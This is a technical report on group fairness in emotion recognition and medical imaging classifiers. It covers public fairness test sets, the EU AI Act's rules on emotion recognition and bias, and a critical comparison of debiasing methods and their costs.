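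Anger in a voice has no equally simple physical definition, so voice tests need other checks. A company can have listeners from several groups rate the same clips and see whether their ratings differ with the speaker's group. It can ask some callers afterwards how they felt, though people may not remember or want to say. It can also have actors from each group read the same neutral sentences calmly, so that raters have little reason to hear anger. Khan and Stinson consider a diverse team of raters ideal but very difficult to arrange for large datasets. This is much easier for a test set of a few thousand clips than for hundreds of thousands of training examples.

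### Public test sets

Several public collections have the group labels that ordinary datasets lack. Meta released the first Casual Conversations in 2021 and a more international second version in 2023. It also built Fair-speech, which contains the spoken commands Herron and colleagues used to measure transcription errors. Its FACET dataset contains the photographs of doctors and nurses used to test CLIP. Sony AI published the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) in November 2025.

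| Test set | Contents | Source of the group labels |
|---|---|---|
| Casual Conversations v2 | 26,467 videos of 5,567 paid participants in seven countries | Mostly self-reported, including age, gender and disability; annotators labelled skin tone |
| Fair-speech | Spoken commands from 593 adults | Self-reported, including ethnicity and native language |
| FACET | About 32,000 photographs showing 50,000 people in 52 occupations and activities | Annotators' perceptions |
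| FHIBE | 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas | Self-reported, including age, pronouns and ancestry |

FHIBE's participants agreed to this use of their pictures, were paid, and can withdraw. Its self-reported labels are suited to testing how a classifier treats people who identify in a certain way, while FACET's perceived labels are suited to testing how it treats people who look a certain way, though they may contain the annotators' biases. FHIBE has fewer than 2,000 people from 81 countries and areas, which is too few for precise results on most single nationalities, let alone combinations.

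None of these datasets was built to test emotion recognition, but they can still expose false alarms. People giving commands to a device or talking to a camera are rarely angry, so if a tool labels 2% of one group's Fair-speech recordings as angry and 8% of another's, most of the difference is probably error. The recordings contain too little real anger to test whether the tool misses it. To test that, a call-centre company needs clips from its own callers, with quotas for each group and labels from more than two raters. A developer who sorts photographs by occupation can use FACET, which tests almost exactly that task.

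### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates emotion recognition according to where a company uses it. It bans AI systems that infer emotions from the faces or voices of people at work, such as call-centre staff, or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that the European Commission's guidelines count recruitment as part of the workplace, and that the exceptions do not cover general monitoring for stress or burnout.

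The ban does not cover customers, but a customer's call also contains an employee's voice. Under the Commission's guidelines, as summarised by the Future of Privacy Forum, companies should make sure that they track no employees and have sufficient safeguards. A tool must therefore separate the two speakers reliably. Data protection law also applies. In 2022, Hungary's data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken it by using AI to analyse the emotions of customers and employees in recorded calls, and ordered the bank to stop.

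The Act classes any emotion recognition it does not ban as "high-risk", which brings extra duties. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) justify this on the grounds that such systems have limited reliability and that expressions of emotion vary between cultures and situations, and even in the same person from one occasion to the next. Hogan Lovells expects the draft to affect call-centre software that detects satisfaction, and notes that relabelling anger as an "angry attitude" does not exempt a company from the rules. The guidelines are not binding, but Jones Day expects authorities to use them as a benchmark (*Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk Under the AI Act*, 2026).

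The high-risk duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to inform people exposed to emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 |
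| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The duties do not apply to a high-risk system placed on the market before its compliance date unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A commercial call-centre tool launched in 2026 could therefore operate for years without meeting the rules on data.

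#### Duties concerning bias

The main rule on bias is in the European Commission's *Article 10*, the amended text of that part of the Act. Developers must examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that could lead to discrimination or harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and take appropriate measures against them. The data must be sufficiently representative, have suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom the system will be used, and reflect the place and setting of use. Under Article 13, the instructions supplied with a system must state its performance for specific groups, where appropriate.

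These duties come close to requiring per-group evaluation, but Article 10 names no measure of fairness, sets no maximum gap between groups, and does not mention pretraining data that another organisation collected. A developer may be unable to find out what those data contained. The amended Act requires component suppliers to agree in writing to give developers of high-risk systems the information they need, but it exempts most tools and components released under a free and open-source licence, the kind of licence OpenAI used for Whisper.

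Technical standards may eventually fill some of these gaps. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) lists only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems as published, and it concerns quality management.

The law also affects how a company can obtain group labels. European law gives special protection to sensitive data such as ethnic origin and health, but not to age or gender, so comparing results for women and men raises fewer legal difficulties than comparing ethnic groups, although ordinary data protection rules apply to both. The new Article 4a permits developers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias when this is strictly necessary. The main condition, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Processing of special categories of personal data for bias detection and correction*, is that other data, including synthetic data,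 would not be sufficient. Developers must also limit re-use of the data, keep them secure and delete them once the bias is corrected, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

The same permission now covers companies that use high-risk systems and those that develop or use other AI systems, so a call centre can test a tool it has bought on callers who have given their ethnicity. The permission already applies, a year before the high-risk duties do. But the regulation states that it does not oblige these companies to look for bias, so the call centre can skip the test even though it knows its callers best.

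Guessing callers' race from their voices is legally riskier. The Act bans systems that use biometric data to infer an individual's race, but it exempts labelling lawfully acquired datasets. That exemption probably covers labelling a stored test set, but it does not cover building race detection into a live product.

Companies that use emotion recognition must already inform the people exposed to it, whether the analysis happens during a call or later. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Companies must disclose that the system is operating but need not explain its purpose. A caller will know that software is analyzing their tone of voice, but not whether it marked them as angry or how often it is wrong about people like them.

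## Methods that reduce the differences, and what they cost

A developer who finds a gap between groups can try to close it in the embeddings, in the training of the head, or in the threshold that turns a score into a decision. Changing who appears in the fine-tuning data is often an easier first step, but the developer may have no more recordings to add. Balancing the pretraining data can also weaken an association, though developers usually have no control over pretraining.

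The gap between two groups can shrink because results improve for the worse-served group or because they decline for the better-served group. Readers can't tell which happened from the gap alone, so each group's own scores matter as much as the difference between them.

### Removing group information from the embeddings

The simplest method finds the direction in which two groups' embeddings differ and flattens it. The developer averages the embeddings of each group, takes the difference between the averages, and subtracts each embedding's component along that difference:

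$$u = \frac{\mu_B - \mu_A}{\lVert \mu_B - \mu_A \rVert}, \qquad z' = z - (u \cdot z)\,u$$

Here $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the average embeddings of groups A and B. The developer then trains a new head on $z'$. Both groups have the same average $z'$, so any linear head gives them the same average score. The developer needs group labels to find $u$ but not to use the finished classifier.

The subtraction also removes any task information that lies along $u$. The invented encoder, for example, turned each clip into a mixed number (the anger signal plus the group signal) and a group number (a tenth of the group signal). When all four kinds of clip are equally common, $u$ points almost entirely along the mixed number, which also carries most of the information about anger.

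| Clip | Mixed number | Group number | What remains after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, calm | -2 | -0.1 | 0.1 |
| Group A, angry | 0 | -0.1 | -0.1 |
| Group B, calm | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Group B, angry | 2 | 0.1 | -0.1 |

A classifier head can still separate calm from angry, and the boundary is now the same for both groups. But the distance between calm and angry clips within a group has fallen from 2 to 0.2, and noise in real recordings would probably obscure it. Whitening the embeddings before the removal avoids this loss because it makes the anger and group signals perpendicular, so removing the group signal leaves the anger signal intact.

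Whitening does not help when anger and group are correlated in the data. If 80% of group B's clips are angry and 20% of group A's are, the groups' averages differ partly because of anger, so making them equal removes some of the anger signal. The remaining signal is proportional to the anger signal minus 0.6 times the group signal. Group B's angry clips then score 0.4 instead of 1, and group A's calm clips score -0.4 instead of -1. These clips make up 80% of the data and are now the closest to the decision boundary.

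In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, removal in the X-ray embeddings helped patients under 40. Overall AUC fell only slightly, and one encoder did slightly worse on the oldest patients. A second set of scans had only small gaps to begin with, so it was a poor test of whether the benefit carries over to other data.

#### ORCA

Instead of deleting information about the speaker, Shamsaie and Modarressi tried to move it out of the way. Their adapter, ORCA (September 2026), leaves the encoder frozen and adds a learned correction to each embedding:

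$$z' = z + U\,\mathrm{GELU}(Vz)$$

The matrix $V$ compresses the embedding to 256 numbers, GELU is a smooth function that mostly passes positive numbers and blocks negative ones, and $U$ expands the result to the original length. $U$ starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged embedding. Three linear heads read $z'$. One learns to group clips by sentence, one by voice and one by expressive style. The training objective is

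$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_a \mathcal{L}_a + \lambda \sum_{a \neq b} \frac{\lVert Q_a^\top Q_b \rVert_F^2}{128}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_a$ is the loss of head $a$ and the columns of $Q_a$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the 128 directions that the head reads. The second sum is zero when the three heads read perpendicular directions. An emotion classifier trained later on $z'$ could then use the directions for style without picking up the voice. Every training batch contains the 24 synthetic voices in equal numbers.

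| Measure | Without ORCA | With ORCA |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage between voice and content, WavLM | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Gender gap in emotion recall, CREMA-D | 4.4 points | 1.8 points |
| Gender gap in CCC for valence, MSP-Podcast | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Word errors, best-served accent | 16.1% | 14.9% |
| Word errors, worst-served accent | 28.7% | 23.5% |

Transcription improved for every accent group, and most for those it had served worst. There is less evidence on emotion recognition. Shamsaie and Modarressi state that no group became worse off, but for emotion they published only the gaps between groups, so readers cannot check whether women's or men's recall changed. CREMA-D has 91 actors, and if individual actors' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, a gender gap has a standard error of about 3 points. Comparing the same actors before and after removes some of that noise, but probably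 not all.

The emotion results may not come from tests on new data either, because the adapter learned from the synthetic grid and from group-balanced portions of the labelled collections, which include CREMA-D and MSP-Podcast. The adapter needs labels for the voices and groups only during training.

Shamsaie and Modarressi's tests show that over half of the reduction in the accent gap in word errors came from parts of the training other than the penalty that keeps the heads apart, although they credit the penalty for the improvement. The gap between the best- and worst-served accents fell from 12.6 points to 8.6 with the full method, and to 10.4 with the penalty switched off. With the penalty on but without balanced batches, leakage stayed low (0.10), but the accent gap on the synthetic grid was 0.029, compared with 0.019 for the full method and 0.041 without the adapter. A developer who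 copied only the penalty would probably get a smaller improvement.

#### FairSplit

Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRSPLIT*, divide the embedding into two parts and let the head see only one. A mask assigns each of the embedding's numbers to a "fair" part, which the head uses, or a "sensitive" part, which it never receives. For number $j$, let $V_j^{(y)}$ be its variance among examples with the same label and $V_j^{(s)}$ its variance among people in the same group. The mask value is

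$$b_j = \frac{V_j^{(s)}}{V_j^{(y)} + V_j^{(s)}}$$

and number $j$ goes to the fair part if $b_j$ is above 0.5. A number that is nearly constant within each class but varies within each group is useful for the task and says little about the group, so it stays.

Many numbers carry both kinds of information, so sorting them is not enough, and training alternates between updating the network and updating the mask. The network's objective adds penalties to the usual classification loss. The most important penalty uses the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, a measure of dependence that also detects nonlinear relationships. Training lowers this measure between the fair part and the group and raises it between the sensitive part and the group, so that group information can move into the sensitive part. On a task with photographs from CelebA, the difference between women and men in the rate of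 positive predictions was 52.8 percentage points with ordinary training, 26.6 with a penalty on the whole embedding, and 18.3 with the full method.

For frozen encoders, the researchers trained a small projection to 256 numbers and learned the fair part while predicting high cheekbones. They then froze that part and trained a new linear head to predict age, without using gender labels. The table gives the gaps between women and men in percentage points.

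| Frozen encoder | Prediction gap, ordinary | Prediction gap, FairSplit | Equalized-odds gap, ordinary | Equalized-odds gap, FairSplit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-L/14) | 21.4 | 9.1 | 23.6 | 4.8 |
| CLIP (ResNet-50) | 23.4 | 12.2 | 29.4 | 8.5 |
| DINOv2 (ViT-L/14) | 23.5 | 9.1 | 35.3 | 7.1 |

The benefit thus carried over to a new task, which has been shown for few of these methods. Both tasks used CelebA, so the benefit was not tested on photographs from another dataset. The main results again do not include separate accuracy figures for women and men.

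All three classifiers kept at least 95% of the original average precision, a measure of how well the scores rank positive examples above negative ones. This percentage understates the loss, because random guessing already has an average precision equal to the share of positives. In the first CelebA task, average precision fell from 84.5 to 80.4. If half of the faces are positive, that drop removes about 12% of the classifier's original advantage over guessing.

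Some loss is unavoidable when the labels differ between groups. A group's error rate is at least the difference between the share of people the classifier flags and the share labelled positive. It follows that

$$\mathrm{err}_A + \mathrm{err}_B \ge |\pi_A - \pi_B| - |r_A - r_B|$$

where $\pi$ is a group's share of positive labels and $r$ its share of positive predictions. In the first CelebA task, the labels differed by 40 points. A perfect classifier would therefore have a prediction gap of 40, and one with a gap of 18.3 must have error rates that add up to at least 21.7 points. Likewise, if raters hear anger in 20% of one group's calls and 40% of another's, a tool that flags both groups equally often must make errors totalling 20 points across the two. In a controlled test, FairSplit's cost in average precision rose from 0.9 to 6.7 points as the difference in labels grew from 5 to 45.

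FairSplit needs accurate group labels during training. With 30% of the gender labels missing, the prediction gap was 28.0 instead of 18.3. With 30% of them wrong, the benefit disappeared. The gap also depends on the decision threshold. On Adult, a set of census records, it was 1.0 point at the usual threshold but 19.8 at the worst one, so changing the threshold later could reopen the gap. Shkabrii and colleagues found that a non-linear probe could still recover the group from the fair part.

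### Changing how the head learns

Training normally minimises the average loss over all examples, which gives small groups little influence. Reweighting corrects for this, as in the age-weighted training of face classifiers, by giving each clip a weight inversely proportional to the number of training clips with the same group and label. If a dataset has 3,357 angry clips from men and 167 from women, each woman's angry clip counts about 20 times as much as a man's. The head still trains on the same 167 clips, with no new voices, and any mislabelled clips among them also gain influence.

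Worst-group optimization drops the average altogether. At each step it calculates every group's loss and adjusts the head to reduce the largest:

$$\min_h \max_g \left( L_g(h) + \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right)$$

Here $L_g(h)$ is the average loss of head $h$ on group $g$, which has $n_g$ clips. The second term is an optional adjustment for small groups. A network can memorise a few dozen clips, and once their training loss is near zero, the method stops giving them weight. With $\lambda = 4$, the adjustment adds 0.4 to the loss of a group with 100 clips and 0.04 to that of a group with 10,000.

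Last-layer retraining comes after ordinary training. The developer keeps the encoder $f_\theta$, discards the head, and fits a new one on a small set $S$ in which every combination of group and label is equally common:

$$\min_{W,\,b} \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} \ell\bigl(W f_\theta(x_i) + b,\; y_i\bigr)$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example. If the encoder was frozen all along, this simply amounts to training the head on balanced data. The refitted heads for children's faces are the clearest success, since they helped children at almost no cost to adults, though mostly within the collections used for training. The balanced set normally requires group labels. Elhabebe, El-Baz and Liu (2026), in *FairEnc*, describe a variant by Qiu and colleagues that avoids them by giving more weight to examples the first classifier got wrong.

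#### Thirteen methods on the same speech

Lin, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *EMO-Debias*, compared 13 methods for reducing gender bias in speech emotion classifiers. To make the bias severe, they cut the training clips for each emotion until one gender had 20 times as many as the other, and left the test clips unchanged. In the podcast data, for instance, anger came mostly from men and sadness mostly from women. The table shows results for small classifier heads on WavLM, with the typical recall gap between women and men in percentage points.

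| Method | F1, podcasts | Recall gap, podcasts | F1, CREMA-D | Recall gap, CREMA-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 19 | 0.65 | 28 |
| Reweighting | 0.37 | 8 | 0.65 | 17 |
| Downsampling | 0.35 | 9 | 0.60 | 9 |
| Worst-group | 0.42 | 19 | 0.63 | 20 |
| Worst-group, adjusted | 0.42 | 16 | 0.62 | 19 |
| Low-variance (no gender labels) | 0.43 | 18 | 0.64 | 21 |
| Adversarial | 0.39 | 52 | 0.64 | 64 |

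Reweighting did best overall. Lin and colleagues describe its F1 as comparable to that of the untreated classifier, which is true for CREMA-D but too favorable for the podcasts, where F1 fell by 0.06, or by 0.05 with a second encoder, XLSR. Worst-group optimization lowered F1 less on the podcasts but also narrowed the gap between groups less.

Downsampling discards clips until each emotion has equal numbers of women and men. At a ratio of 20 to 1, this removes most of the data. In one of the CREMA-D training sets, it leaves 166 of 1,776 clips, but F1 falls only from 0.65 to 0.60. Classifier heads on a good frozen encoder evidently need few examples, so downsampling can be a reasonable choice for a developer with an imbalanced dataset.

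None of the methods did quite as well as training on equal numbers of women and men. With that balance and no correction, the recall gap was 8 points on the podcasts, with an F1 of 0.41, and 10 points on CREMA-D, with an F1 of 0.68.

The five methods that used no gender labels helped less. The low-variance method in the table pulls the embeddings of each emotion toward a common centre, which is meant to remove differences between speakers. On the podcasts, it reduced the gap by one point.

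Adversarial training here penalised the model for revealing gender. It nearly eliminated the difference in how often the model predicted each emotion for women and men, but it more than doubled the recall gap on both datasets. The researchers suggest that emotions often occur together, and that removing gender information disturbed the relationships among them.

A simpler explanation may be an error in the calculation. Overall F1 always lies between the F1 for women and the F1 for men. On the podcasts, the adversarial model had an overall F1 of 0.39 and a typical F1 gap between women and men of 0.48. If the test set had similar numbers of women and men, the F1 would be roughly 0.6 for one gender and 0.15 for the other. The higher of these would be far above the overall F1 of any other method in the study. That would be remarkable for a method designed only to hide gender, and an error seems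 at least as likely.

Scores for each gender would settle the question, but the study reports only gaps and overall scores. Those results also don't show whether reweighting on the podcasts helped the worse-served gender or mainly hurt the other. The study trained and tested each classifier on the same collection, so the gains are untested on recordings from other collections.

#### Changing the voices with CO-VADA

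The method in *CO-VADA* (June 2025) needs no group labels. It generates training clips in which the emotion stays the same and the voice changes, in five steps:

1. Train an emotion classifier and stop early, while it still relies on the easiest patterns.
2. Calculate its loss on every training clip.
3. Split each emotion's clips into a confident half and an uncertain half. The uncertain half should contain more speakers who break the usual pattern, such as men who sound happy in a dataset where most happy clips come from women.
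4. Pair clips from the two halves at random. Use voice-conversion software to make the confident clip sound like the speaker of the uncertain one, and keep its emotion label.
5. Add the converted clips to the originals and train a new classifier.

On CREMA-D with the same 20-to-1 imbalance, the recall gap between women and men fell from 27.8 to 23.3 points, while F1 barely changed (0.651 to 0.653). Reweighting, which uses gender labels, reduced the gap to 17 points with the same kind of encoder and the same F1, so the labels were useful when available.

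Most of the benefit came from changing voices at all, since pairing clips at random, without steps 1 to 3, gave a gap of 24.0 points. The gap fell from 27.9 to 22.9 points for fear, but only from 37.9 to 37.4 for happiness. Plots show similar improvements by race and age. The procedure also worked on two other datasets, but the researchers retrained the classifier each time, so these results don't show whether one trained classifier would stay fairer on new callers. There are no separate scores for women and men. Conversion software may also distort the tone of voice, which would make the copied emotion label wrong.

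### Retraining CLIP with a fairness penalty

The methods so far leave a large encoder alone or alter what comes out of it. FairCLIP, which Luo and colleagues proposed in 2024 for diagnosing glaucoma from eye scans, instead fine-tunes CLIP with an extra term:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} + \lambda \sum_{\alpha} d(\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{D}_\alpha)$$

For each scan in a batch, CLIP calculates how similar it is to the patient's own clinical note. $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of these similarities over all patients, and $\mathcal{D}_\alpha$ is the distribution within group $\alpha$. The Sinkhorn distance, $d$, measures how much work it would take to reshape one distribution into the other. Training requires a group label for each patient. Luo and colleagues reported that the method made diagnosis fairer and more accurate.

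Bakker, Bernardy and colleagues (2025), in *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"*, could not confirm this. They ran the original code three times per setting on the same 10,000 scans and compared FairCLIP with CLIP after standard fine-tuning. The table gives the AUC, multiplied by 100, for versions of FairCLIP trained to equalise each attribute.

| Patients | Ordinary fine-tuning | FairCLIP |
|---|---|---|
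| Asian | 73.4 | 72.4 |
| Black | 71.5 | 68.4 |
| White | 68.7 | 64.5 |
| Women | 67.2 | 63.2 |
| Men | 74.1 | 69.0 |
| Hispanic | 59.8 | 55.9 |
| Non-Hispanic | 70.5 | 65.7 |
| Spanish-speaking | 62.8 | 50.9 |
| English-speaking | 70.3 | 64.4 |

Every group did worse under FairCLIP. The gap between women and men shrank from 6.9 points to 5.8, but only because performance fell more for men. Results varied a good deal between runs, and with a larger version of CLIP some groups did slightly better under FairCLIP. On the FairFace photographs, the penalty made no clear difference. Elhabebe and colleagues separately found that FairCLIP also had a lower zero-shot AUC (63 to 66, depending on the attribute) than their CLIP baseline (68).

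The penalty reduced the Sinkhorn distances, often by a factor of ten or more. The problem is probably that these distances have little to do with diagnosis. They are based on how well a scan matches its own note, whereas a diagnosis depends on whether the scan is closer to a text about glaucoma or to one about its absence. Two groups can have identical distributions of scan-note similarity even when diagnosis is far less reliable for one of them.

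Bakker and colleagues also found that the original code did not match the published description. The code rescaled each group's similarities, calculated them with a different formula, and chose the best model using the test set, which tends to make results look better than they are. A corrected version performed about as well as ordinary fine-tuning when trained on gender and much worse when trained on race.

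#### FairEnc

FairEnc (May 2026) treats clinical notes as a separate source of bias, since many begin with the patient's age, race and sex. A language model first rewrites each note without those details, then produces five more versions with random demographic details. Fine-tuning makes the text encoder's representations of these versions more similar, so it learns to ignore the patient's demographics. For the scans, a penalty reduces the statistical dependence between image features and four attributes (race, gender, ethnicity and language), and an adversarial classifier serves a similar purpose. Training uses group labels for all four attributes.

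Elhabebe and colleagues tested it on the scans from the FairCLIP study and on a new collection of 1,158 photographs from 656 patients in Egypt, taken with a different kind of camera. For the Egyptian photographs, they trained new linear heads on the frozen encoders.

| AUC × 100 | US scans, CLIP | US scans, FairEnc | Egypt, CLIP | Egypt, FairEnc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 68.4 | 74.0 | 75.1 | 71.7 |
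| Women | 65.4 | 71.3 | 76.0 | 71.8 |
| Men | 72.3 | 77.5 | 72.9 | 70.0 |

On the American scans, diagnosis improved for all the groups, but AUC rose by 3 points for Hispanic patients and by 6 for other patients, so the gap between them widened.

With FairEnc, the difference in positive predictions between women and men in Egypt halved, from 2.2 points to 1.1. The equalized-odds gap between age groups also fell, from 9.7 points to 6.5, although training did not use age. But the AUC fell for both sexes and all three age groups, by 7.5 points among patients under 30. The overall AUC varied between runs by about as much as it dropped, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

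The American results may be partly due to luck. Doubling or halving the weight of any one of the three main penalties raised the average equalized-odds gap from 8.7 points to between 12 and 16. A developer with different data would be unlikely to find the best settings without a large validation set for each group.

### A separate threshold for each group

The last place to act is the decision itself. Recall the invented X-ray tool that ranked scans equally well in two groups but gave every scan from group B a score 0.4 too high. It flagged scans with a score above 0.65. The developer can leave the encoder and head alone and use a different cut-off for each group:

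$$\text{flag } x \text{ if } s(x) > t_g$$

where $s(x)$ is the score and $t_g$ the threshold for the patient's group. Raising group B's threshold by 0.4 cancels the shift.

| | Group A, threshold 0.65 | Group B, threshold 0.65 | Group B, threshold 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans with the disease flagged | 80% | 89% | 80% |
| Scans without the disease flagged | 26% | 40% | 26% |

The groups now have equal error rates, and healthy patients in group B get fewer false alarms. Patients in group B who have the disease are worse off, because the tool misses 20% of them instead of 11%. Lowering group A's threshold to 0.25 would also equalise the rates. The tool would then find more disease in group A but also raise more false alarms there.

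This method is transparent and takes few resources, but it requires knowing each person's group whenever the classifier is used, not only during development. Hospitals usually have a patient's age and sex on file, but call centres rarely know a caller's ethnicity, and in the European Union they are not allowed to infer race from a caller's voice.

The thresholds can also become outdated, and they are imprecise when chosen from few scans. With 100 healthy scans from a group, an estimated false-alarm rate of 26% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Racial gaps in false alarms can differ between hospitals, so thresholds chosen at one may not suit another.

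Separate thresholds can fully remove the differences only if the scores rank people equally well in every group. Suppose a tool detects 90% of angry callers in group A and 70% in group B, and wrongly flags 10% of the other callers in each group. If no threshold does better for group B, the only way to equalise both rates is to make group A's results worse. The developer could discard 22.5% of group A's flags at random and flag 2.5% of its unflagged callers at random. This would give group A the same 70% and 10% rates as group B, but group B's results would not improve.

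### Making the better-served group worse off

A tool that guessed at random for everyone would satisfy equalized odds, and by most published measures it would count as an improvement. Philosophers use the term "levelling down" for reducing inequality by making some people worse off and no one better off. Few companies would choose something as absurd as random guessing, but FairCLIP in the reproduction and FairEnc in Egypt had the same effect less visibly, and more cases could go unnoticed in studies that report only gaps.

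Levelling down, which makes groups more equal by worsening results for the better-served group, is hard to defend in diagnosis because missing more glaucoma in men does not help women. The case is different when people compete for something scarce. If a call centre has three supervisors and the tool sends them to too many calm callers from one group, angry callers from the other group wait longer, so cutting the needless flags helps them. There is also a case for accepting a small loss in one group in exchange for a large gain in another, as when age-weighted training made one network better on older faces and slightly worse on younger adults.

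Developers usually choose the setting with the smallest gap between groups, which makes such losses more likely. Shkabrii and colleagues, for example, took the setting with the smallest prediction gap among those that kept 95% of the original average precision, a rule that permits a loss for both groups. Suppose one setting classifies 90% of group A and 80% of group B correctly, and another classifies 78% and 77% correctly. A developer who wants the smallest gap would pick the second, even though the first is more accurate for both groups. Choosing the best result for the worst-served group would select the first.
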